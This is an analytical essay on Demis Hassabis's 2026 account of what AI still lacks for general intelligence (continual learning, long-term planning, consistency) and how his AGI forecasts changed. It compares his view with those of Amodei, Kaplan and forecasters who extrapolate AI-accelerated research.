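# Continual learning, consistency and long-term planning: what Demis Hassabis said AI still lacks for general intelligence

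## What Hassabis said in New Delhi

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI with the full range of human mental abilities. AI developers disagree about how close present systems are to it and what they still lack. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave one of the more specific answers at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. He said that today's systems do not keep learning after release, cannot plan over years, and perform inconsistently, so that a system may solve a very hard mathematics problem and then get an easy one wrong. To get further, he would keep the large models that companies already build and add reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and planning on top of them.

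Hassabis came to AI through computer games and neuroscience. As a teenager he worked on the simulation game Theme Park, and he later earned a doctorate at University College London and studied memory and the hippocampus, a brain region memory depends on. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. He and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. In February 2026 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the unit that makes the Gemini models.

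He gave up that post in August. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, wrote that the 5 August announcement came at a difficult time for Google, when its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several senior researchers had left. Hassabis was therefore responsible for Gemini when he spoke in New Delhi, but since August he has only advised on it.

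### How a model is made and used

Much of what Hassabis said concerns how companies now build foundation models, which are large neural networks that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are examples. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights.

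Pretraining uses the most data. The developer splits a huge amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gives probability p to the token that comes next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

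A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts a task several times, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find ones that were not in its examples.

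After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and conversations with users don't change them. Apart from its weights, the model can use only what is in its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the window, which researchers call in-context learning. Once those examples drop out of the window, no trace of them remains in the weights.

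### The three gaps

The session was part of a research symposium on the summit's third day. Hassabis was the first keynote speaker, ahead of the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, according to DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026). His keynote was a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the engineering institute IIT Madras. Asked whether current systems match human intelligence, Hassabis replied, "I don't think we are there yet", according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. Newspapers and agencies quoted parts of what he said next. The longest quotations about what AI still lacks come from the Indian news agency ANI, in The Tribune's *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026).

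Hassabis began with continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from new experience after the main training. He said that after companies train their systems in various ways, the systems are "kind of frozen and then put out into the world". He wanted them to learn "online from experience" (as it happens) and perhaps adapt to the situation and the task, which he said today's systems don't do.

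Taken literally, that is slightly overstated, because a model does adapt to whatever is in its context window. Hassabis had made the distinction more precisely the day before in Bengaluru, in a public conversation with Govindan Rangarajan, director of the Indian Institute of Science. In the institute's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), an audience member asks how foundation models handle memory. Hassabis answers that the context window is a bad approximation of the hippocampus and more like working memory, the handful of items a person can hold in mind at once. People can hold about seven digits and Gemini a million tokens, but he called the machine's method "brute force". The model keeps everything, although most of it is irrelevant, and then has to search through it all. A million tokens also covers only about twenty minutes of video for Project Astra, a Google assistant meant to work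 on smart glasses.

Human memory keeps a few moments that may turn out to be useful. Hassabis thought that AI systems might be missing a way to forget, and perhaps also a way to estimate, when storing a memory, how much it would help later learning. He said that his laboratory was researching how to make that estimate. So his complaint is mainly about what AI systems retain. A system with fixed weights doesn't get better at handling an obstacle by meeting it repeatedly, unless someone saves notes for it or retrains it.

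Hassabis spoke only briefly about planning. He said that AI systems can plan over the short term, but people plan over years, and the systems "don't really have that capability at the moment". Planning here means choosing actions by first working out where they lead over several steps. Hassabis didn't specify how long the short term is. He did ask for plans that are "coherent", which seems to me the important word, since any chatbot will write a five-year plan on request.

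People who train for a profession or run a research programme have the harder task of acting on a plan, finding out that part of it was wrong, and revising the rest while keeping the same aim. On that reading, AI's weakness in long-term planning comes partly from its weakness in continual learning, since a system that retains nothing from the first year has little basis for revising its plan in the second.

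Hassabis said consistency was "probably one of the biggest issues". A consistent system performs equally well on tasks of equal or lesser difficulty, and when the same task is reworded. He called today's systems "jagged intelligences", very good at certain things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". For example, he said, systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and still make mistakes in elementary maths "if you pose the question in a certain way".

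MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* paraphrases Hassabis's standard that experts don't fail at easier versions of problems they have mastered. This somewhat overstates experts' reliability, since they do make arithmetic mistakes. But a person's success at hard problems is still good evidence that they can solve easier ones, while a jagged system's success is much weaker evidence. Anyone who wants to hand over a job of a hundred steps, most of them easy, relies on that evidence, which is enough reason to rank this gap high.

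### Foundation models with planning on top

Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, gives the fullest quotation from Hassabis on the way forward. The article has some dictation errors, such as "guard whales" for guardrails, so individual words may be wrong. Hassabis said foundation models like Gemini would be "a critical part of the ultimate AGI solution". He thought it sensible to start from these models and the information already available, treat what they have learned as "almost like a model of how the world works", and add reinforcement learning and planning on top.

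The reasoning is that, to plan, a system has to predict the results of its possible actions. In a board game the rules determine those results exactly, but no set of rules does this for a drug trial or a building project. A network that has learned to predict text about such things has also learned, at least in part, which events tend to lead to which others, and a planner could use that knowledge. Reinforcement learning would then teach the system which courses of action succeed.

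Hassabis's "almost" is an important qualification, because predicting what people write about the world differs from predicting what an action will do to it. In Bengaluru he used the term "world model" for a different system, Genie 3, which turns a typed description into a playable scene and could keep that scene coherent for only a minute. It is also unclear from the proposal how much of the reinforcement learning would be new, since developers already use it before release. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that he is nearly certain foundation models will be part of the first AGI systems but unsure whether they will be enough on their own.

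The roadmap can be compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. It is unclear whether Hassabis made this comparison in the session. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions AlphaGo and then paraphrases him as envisaging foundation models combined with planning techniques from game-playing systems. The main press reports do not quote him saying this.

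In an interview with Big Technology, which CMSWire reprinted, Hassabis was asked how to solve continual learning. He offered AlphaGo's successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as clues, since both had learned from their own play. He conceded that games are much easier than "the messy real world" and said the question now was whether those methods would blend with big foundation models. The link between the AlphaGo family and long-term planning comes from a reporter's summary rather than Hassabis's own words.

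### The definition of AGI and the Einstein test

Hassabis's definition of AGI explains why he gave these gaps such weight. He told the Bengaluru audience that AGI is a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and that he had used this definition since he started working on it twenty to thirty years ago. Under this definition, strengths do not make up for weaknesses, so a system that outperforms every mathematician is still not AGI if it cannot learn from last week's work. Someone who defined AGI by the share of paid work a system can do would see the same gaps as practical problems to work around with saved notes or human supervision, and might announce AGI while all three remained.

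Hassabis measures AI against humans because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. A member of the audience asked why anyone should want an intelligence similar to ours when AI could complement it. Hassabis suggested in reply that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can in principle carry out any computation, and that other animals are not general enough to serve as a model. This is a good argument that generality is achievable, but a weaker one that it requires every human ability. Hassabis partly conceded this when he called human abilities "the only set that we know of". He also argued on economic grounds that one general system that transfers to specialised fields is probably more efficient to develop than hundreds of separate ones.

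His list of what was missing changed with the occasion. In Bengaluru he named "true creativity" first, then continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. At Google's own event in New Delhi, he named creativity, long-term planning and better use of memory (The Singju Post, 2026). Only long-term planning appears every time. His forecasts were about as loose. He put AGI perhaps five to eight years away in the session with Ravindran and at least another five to ten at the Google event. These were spoken answers to broad questions, so it would be a mistake to read the three gaps as a worked-out taxonomy.

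ANI's quotations from the session with Ravindran leave out creativity, their most substantial omission. Hassabis discussed it in Bengaluru as part of scientific taste, which he divided into intuition and creativity. He thought this taste was probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. It shows in asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis. He suspected that machines would have to do their own experiments to acquire it, as graduate students do.

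He also proposed testing whether a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Indian Institute of Science transcript of his Bengaluru talk dates the theory to 1950, a misprint for 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the right year and Hassabis's name for the idea, the Einstein Test. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that he proposed the test in New Delhi and says Einstein succeeded "decades later", perhaps from the same mishearing of fifteen as fifty. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) also attributes the test to the New Delhi summit, along with a remark about his unchanging definition that appears almost word for word in the Bengaluru transcript. Hassabis may have repeated himself, or reporters may have merged the two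 talks.

The cut-off date ensures that the system cannot have read the answer. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had seen that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, but he did not yet have the mathematics of curved spacetime. He worked from 1907 to 1915 to turn that insight about gravity into general relativity, learning a new branch of geometry and spending a long time on a version that turned out to be wrong. So the test draws on lasting learning and long-term planning as well as creativity.

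The test has problems as a test of AGI in Hassabis's own sense. Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail it, so a failure would be little evidence about whether a system has ordinary human abilities. It would also be hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining, and a few later documents included by mistake could reveal the theory. A pass wouldn't establish that a system is AGI either, since a jagged system might derive general relativity and still get simple arithmetic wrong.

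## Hassabis's case: foundation models plus one or two breakthroughs

Hassabis gave the fullest statement of his wider position in the same Big Technology interview in which he offered AlphaZero as a clue. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz recorded it in Davos in January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit. Kantrowitz raised a sceptic's complaint that an AI can search the web but won't remember what it learns, which might be a limit of large language models themselves. Hassabis replied that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He expected them to concern continual learning, memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning.

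Hassabis was sure that foundation models would be a key part of the final system but not that they would be enough, much as he would later say in New Delhi. He rejected Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He thought scaling up existing methods might supply the missing abilities, but if pushed he would bet on one or two big new ideas. In April, he said on the podcast 20VC that there was "a 50/50 chance" that something was missing, according to a transcript on the site Versolexis.

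In the same April interview he called continual learning one of the "big things missing". The two remarks are consistent only if more computing power and steady refinement could sometimes produce a missing ability without a new idea. He has never defined how large an idea must be to count as a breakthrough, though his past examples include AlphaGo and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also said in Davos that scaling involves innovation, so even in hindsight it may be hard to tell whether he was right.

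### Why he builds on foundation models

Hassabis's confidence in foundation models comes partly from having been surprised by them. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, he said that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. DeepMind's early work had taken a different approach, with a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen by trial and reward.

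He has two explanations for it. Text may contain more about the world than linguists assumed, and the people who rate a model's answers during training pass on a little of their experience of the world with each rating. He called this second channel "very low bandwidth", and a rating does carry far less information than the event it draws on.

Much information is hard to convey through either channel. In a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's own podcast, also on Versolexis, Hassabis said that spatial relations, movement and smell are hard to put into words, and that robots and assistants would therefore need world models, which predict how things move and what causes what. These are reasons to start from foundation models, but they don't settle whether such models are enough.

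His other reason is that scaling still improves models. He said in April that early language models almost doubled in performance with each generation, and that this had to slow down. But he objects to people who take "diminishing returns" to mean no returns. He called the returns still "very substantial", and in Davos he saw room for improvement in pretraining, in later training and in letting models think for longer before they answer. If training data runs out, models can generate their own in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. He gave no figures for how quickly the returns are shrinking, so readers can't tell from his account when scaling would stop being worthwhile.

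Computing power also matters to the search for new ideas. Hassabis said researchers have to test an idea at a reasonable scale, or it may fail when it goes into the main system. Because the same chips serve both purposes, spending on scale and spending on science are less distinct than they are usually presented. He described DeepMind's effort as roughly half scaling and half innovation, which is consistent with his view that the odds are even.

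Hassabis has a commercial interest in this view. Google sells access to Gemini, and he credits Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. The company would therefore benefit if foundation models remained the base and new ideas decided the winner. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from other sources.

### The argument from the brain

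Hassabis was a student at Cambridge when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov. He told the Stanford audience that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than the machine did. Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer at chess and also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics. Deep Blue, which combined hand-written rules with brute-force search, could only play chess. Hassabis took this to mean that the machine was missing something, even though it played superb chess.

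In April Hassabis explained how he thinks the brain manages the selective memory he finds missing from context windows. During sleep, the brain replays the day's memories and works some of them into what it already knows, a process called consolidation. AI developers haven't worked out how to do the equivalent with a model that took months to train. In a June interview, published in translation by the Chinese portal Sina as *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he divided the problem into extracting the useful fraction of the input, integrating it with existing knowledge, and doing so without overwriting that knowledge.

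Hassabis also said in New Delhi that AI is still far less efficient than the brain, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to pretrain models, and most people can pick up a new card game after a few rounds. His contrast in New Delhi between the evenness of human experts and the jaggedness of AI systems is part of the same argument.

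These comparisons show that one physical system can combine selective memory, quick learning and consistent performance. The sleep example also suggests a mechanism to try. But nothing about the brain implies that AI is one or two discoveries away from matching it. Evolution may have needed dozens of separate mechanisms, and a critic of language models can point to the same brain and conclude that developers should start again. The estimate of "one or two breakthroughs" is Hassabis's judgment as a researcher, and he has not published an argument for it.

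### What stayed on the list and what came and went

In January 2025, a year before Davos, Hassabis gave a somewhat different list of missing abilities. He named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into parts and those parts into smaller ones, and added that systems were not consistent (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). He also said that systems could not invent their own scientific hypotheses.

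Memory has stayed on Hassabis's list most persistently, if long-term memory and continual learning count as one item. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he sometimes seems to use the terms interchangeably. By 2026 he usually said continual learning, which is a stronger requirement, since a system could store every fact it encounters without getting better at its work. Planning has been on the list almost as persistently, although his emphasis moved from nested goals to long periods of time, and in April 2026 he named both kinds. He listed consistency in January 2025, December 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, but did not include it among the likely breakthroughs he named in Davos.

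Reasoning gradually dropped off Hassabis's list. By December 2025 models could spend extra time thinking before they answered, but he said they didn't reliably use that time to check their work, and that "maybe we're only 50% of the way there". In Davos he listed long-term reasoning instead, and in New Delhi and on 20VC he left it out. He didn't say in any of these interviews that reasoning, or any other item, had been solved. In the December conversation he also added a new item, a measure of how confident a model is in a whole statement, which its next-token probabilities don't provide.

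Hassabis links world models to long-term planning. In Davos, he said that a system needs to understand the mechanics and causes of the world to plan over long periods, as a robot would by imagining many possible courses of action. In April he mentioned world models only as one thing that might still require a breakthrough. He also cited Genie, DeepMind's interactive world model, as an example of the field moving faster than he expected.

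Hassabis treats creativity mainly as a standard for AGI. Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment* reports that in New Delhi he included it in his definition of AGI, alongside long-term planning. In Davos he had said that systems were nowhere near true invention, however many Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) they solved. In June he said he wanted a future AlphaGo to invent a game as deep as Go, which he said current systems couldn't do. His version of the Einstein test that month differed from the one he gave in Bengaluru. A system with knowledge up to 1901 would have to produce special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905.

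Hassabis's list mixes possible mechanisms, such as continual learning, with results that several mechanisms might produce together, such as consistency and creativity. One or two breakthroughs seem too few for a list of five or six items, but less so if some of the items share a cause. Better world models might improve planning, for example, and a model that could judge its own confidence would probably make fewer of the careless mistakes that Hassabis calls jagged.

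### The forecasts

Hassabis's forecasts changed more than his list of what AI still lacks. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reported that he gave a forecast of five to eight years. The next day, he told the summit "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). The table shows his main forecasts and what he said was missing on each occasion.

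| Date | Forecast | Implied years | Named as missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 | reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | Kantrowitz |
| January 2026, Davos | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | continual learning, memory, efficient context, long-term reasoning and planning, creativity, physical skill | Kantrowitz |
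| 18 February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 | continual learning, long-term planning, consistency | IANS for the forecast |
| 19 February 2026 | maybe within five years | by 2031 | no list | dig.watch |
| April 2026, 20VC | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | continual learning, memory, long-term and hierarchical planning, consistency | Versolexis |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | no list | McDowell |
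| October 2026, WSJ Magazine | two to three years | 2028–2029 | the Einstein Test as the standard | Kanchwala |

Hassabis made his Stanford forecast in May, in the week of Google's developer conference. It is often dated to June, and Stanford published the transcript on 18 June. He said 2030 plus or minus a year, which is often reported as "three to five years", an equivalent range at the time. The Chinese news site The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) gives the range as three to five years and then adds the one-year margin again.

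Hassabis's forecast shortened over 2026, as the press reported in October when he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer". But the October range lies entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, so he had moved away from his original dates and then returned to them. His longest forecast, from Davos, came with an unusually demanding description of AGI, which included the creativity of Picasso and Mozart and the physical skill of elite athletes. That may explain some of the difference. The two forecasts he gave a day apart in February also suggest that a difference of a year or two means little.

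In 2026 he was optimistic mostly because of agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. At Stanford he said that agents and tool use had become useful that year, and that several technologies were coming together sooner than he had expected. In Axios's *AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026), he said he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He also saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make the engineers who build AI more productive, although the systems were not yet improving on their own.

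The Paper also cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, as a basis for the October forecast. It quotes no statement from Hassabis to support this, and a $2.1 billion funding round for specialised drug design is little evidence about general intelligence.

Hassabis also admitted to Axios that he had picked some "provocative" terms, such as his line about standing in the "foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists prepare. There is no sign that he chose his dates for AGI for the same purpose. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called AGI "probably only a few short years away" and wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen.

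### Whether the list fits the forecast

The Effective Altruism Forum post, written after the December podcast, argues that Hassabis's list is incompatible with his forecast. It questions why several problems that are decades old would be solved within five years, noting that papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning go back to the early 1990s. Hassabis also doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. According to the post, most of the new money goes into scaling language models and image and video generators, and very little into the new science he says AGI needs.

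The post also cites failed predictions, from the hopes of AI's founders in the 1950s to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. The second example is less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei's forecast seems to have been reasonable but too early.

The post proposes forecasting each missing capability separately and predicts that doing so would make most people's timelines longer. The arithmetic supports this if the problems are independent. If each has a 70% chance of being solved by some date, the chance of solving three by then is 0.7³, or about 34%, and the chance of solving five is about 17%. But if a single discovery would solve all of them, the chance remains 70%. The result depends heavily on whether the problems share a cause, which nobody knows.

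Hassabis can reply that how long a problem has been open is a poor guide to how much longer it will stay open. Protein folding had been open for fifty years, and he recalled at Stanford that most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years off. Biologists had determined the structures of only about 150,000 of some 200 million proteins, which is little data for machine learning. DeepMind started on the problem after AlphaGo's match in 2016 and announced AlphaFold2 in late 2020. DeepMind's Atari program went months without winning a point at Pong, then quickly learned to win whole games. In his experience, once a method works at all, researchers can usually improve it fast.

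This is good evidence that old problems can be solved suddenly, but both examples had a clear way to score success. Pong has points, and biologists could compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. There is no agreed way to score what a system should remember from everyday experience, and a five-year plan takes five years to test. Agents that speed up programming would help researchers try more ideas, but they can't shorten the test of a long-term plan unless a simulation can replace the real-world test.

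His other reply is that the breakthroughs may not be necessary. The post treats every missing capability as a problem for new science, but Hassabis thinks scaling might solve some or all of them. In April he gave a 50% chance that present methods are enough. Assuming a 90% chance that they would then reach AGI within five years, this contributes 45 percentage points to his forecast. To reach 75% overall, a modest reading of "very good chance", he would still need a 60% chance that any necessary breakthroughs arrive in time. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 90% and 75%. Doubt about whether breakthroughs are needed makes his forecast easier to defend, but he still has to be optimistic about achieving them.

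Hassabis probably didn't derive the date from the list. Asked in April whether AGI was closer than he had thought, he answered "Not really". He recalled that around 2010 his co-founder Shane Legg had extrapolated growth in computing power and progress in algorithms to predict that AGI would take about twenty years, and Hassabis thought the field was "pretty much on track". Such a forecast assumes that researchers will keep solving problems as they arise, so the date can stay near 2030 even as the list changes. But it gives no specific reason to expect that a particular item, such as continual learning, will be solved in time. That would require the separate forecasts requested in the post, and the closest Hassabis came to one in these interviews was his estimate that reasoning was half done.

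## Two rival views: present methods suffice, or language models are the wrong base

Hassabis gives roughly even odds that present methods are enough for AGI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks they will probably get most or all of the way there. Yann LeCun and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton think language models are the wrong base, so a better Gemini or Claude would still lack what general intelligence requires. All four mostly agree about what today's systems do badly but disagree about the cause.

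### Amodei's case for present methods

Dario Amodei gave the fullest account of the first view in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He started from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It holds that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: computing power, the amount, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that keeps working as everything scales up, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward.

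For years developers had good evidence of steady gains only from the first objective. Amodei says they now see the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Scores on maths contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and Anthropic finds this on many other kinds of task. (It also means that each equal gain costs twice as much as the last.)

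He expects broader training to help reinforcement learning generalise, as it did for pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise, enough to continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them. Reinforcement learning began with maths contests, moved on to code and now covers many other tasks. On this account, developers who train a model on office software want to give it enough variety to handle programs it wasn't trained on, rather than teach it every program.

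Amodei sees two substitutes for continual learning. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning lets it pick up the details of a particular job. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter version of human learning on the job, and said a million tokens can hold days of such learning. He said the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center.

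Patel objected that his own video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He said language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, and he can't help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a capable enough system would read the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, question the staff, and then do the job. He said people who use Claude for programming rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it reads the code.

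Patel replied that code is unusual because it already records much of what a newcomer has to learn. The disagreement seems to depend on how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is written down. A long enough context window could replace months on the job if most of that knowledge is, but somebody would have to write it down first if it exists mainly in the worker's habits and judgment.

For text, the window needn't be absurdly long. If a job involves 30,000 tokens of reading and conversation a day, six months of it, or about 125 working days, comes to 3.75 million tokens. Video would need a much longer window. At the rate Hassabis gave for Project Astra, a million tokens for about twenty minutes, one eight-hour day would take 24 million.

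Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem. Developers have to train the model on longer inputs and store more intermediate results in the chips' memory while the model runs. Patel pointed out that windows had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then roughly stalled, and that users report worse answers when the window is very full. Amodei replied that quality can drop when a company trains a model on short inputs and serves it with long ones. That would account for some of the decline, but it doesn't address Hassabis's complaint that a window keeps everything, relevant or not.

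Amodei claims that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. But Anthropic is working on it, and he saw a good chance of a solution within one or two years. He has also suggested that leaving continual learning out might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

He was 90% confident of reaching his country of geniuses within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three. Most of his remaining technical doubt concerned work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He thought skill was already carrying over to such work from tasks with checkable answers. But long-term planning, one of Hassabis's three gaps, is this kind of work, so it is where his confidence was weakest.

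### What Kaplan's figures show

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published unusually detailed evidence about where progress comes from. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of Claude models going back to 2023. This is the average of the −log p penalty from pretraining, so a lower loss means the raw model predicts text better. The loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later.

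Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) took from his charts. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the loss figures are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
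| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, largely because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

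Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Such progress means getting more capability from the same amount of computation, through better data, network designs or training recipes. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier below that figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

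This counts against the view that AI needs only bigger training runs, but Amodei doesn't hold that view. His list of ingredients includes better data and a good objective, and every model in the table came from pretraining followed by some form of further training. No developer had to stop and wait for a missing component. Whether the evidence favours Hassabis, who says that new ideas matter as much as scale, depends on what he means by "breakthrough". Kaplan's figures show that breakthroughs drive progress if training a model to reason at length counts as one, but they show several years of rapid progress without a breakthrough if only something as large as the transformer counts.

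Ideas are also hard to separate from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such methods illustrate the risk Hassabis sees in testing ideas at too small a scale. Davidson guesses that they distort companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress only slightly, because companies probably measure it every few months. Kaplan, like Hassabis, thinks the search for ideas needs a great deal of compute, which he still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

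The figures fit Amodei's view slightly better, because capability kept rising with the same general approach. But they are weak evidence about the three gaps, because a model could gain sixty points on a set of benchmarks and still retain nothing from one week to the next.

### AI that finds the missing idea

Someone can agree with Hassabis that something is missing and still hold that present methods suffice indirectly. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and on this view present methods are enough to build a system that finds what is missing.

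Evidence for this has grown quickly. In February Amodei estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, which shows heavy use of the models but not eight times the progress. In November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence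 within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on METR's estimate.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, rebuilt its forecasts around METR's number. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. All of them now think that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will likely come to prefer relying on AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

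They forecast by extending trends instead of counting missing abilities. A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

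These forecasters have no product to promote, and they want an industry-wide pause. But less than three months earlier, versions of their model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. After such a large correction, the model could easily need another, in either direction.

The argument is still powerful. A missing idea that would take ten years to find at the old pace would take five at twice that pace, and a little over two if the pace started at double and then doubled every year. A sceptic who thinks continual learning is a decade away at the old pace could accept a date close to Amodei's.

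The argument is weakest in how it defines pace. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for experiments. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, and a company needs about 3.5 times the labour to double its pace without more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for them to use. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

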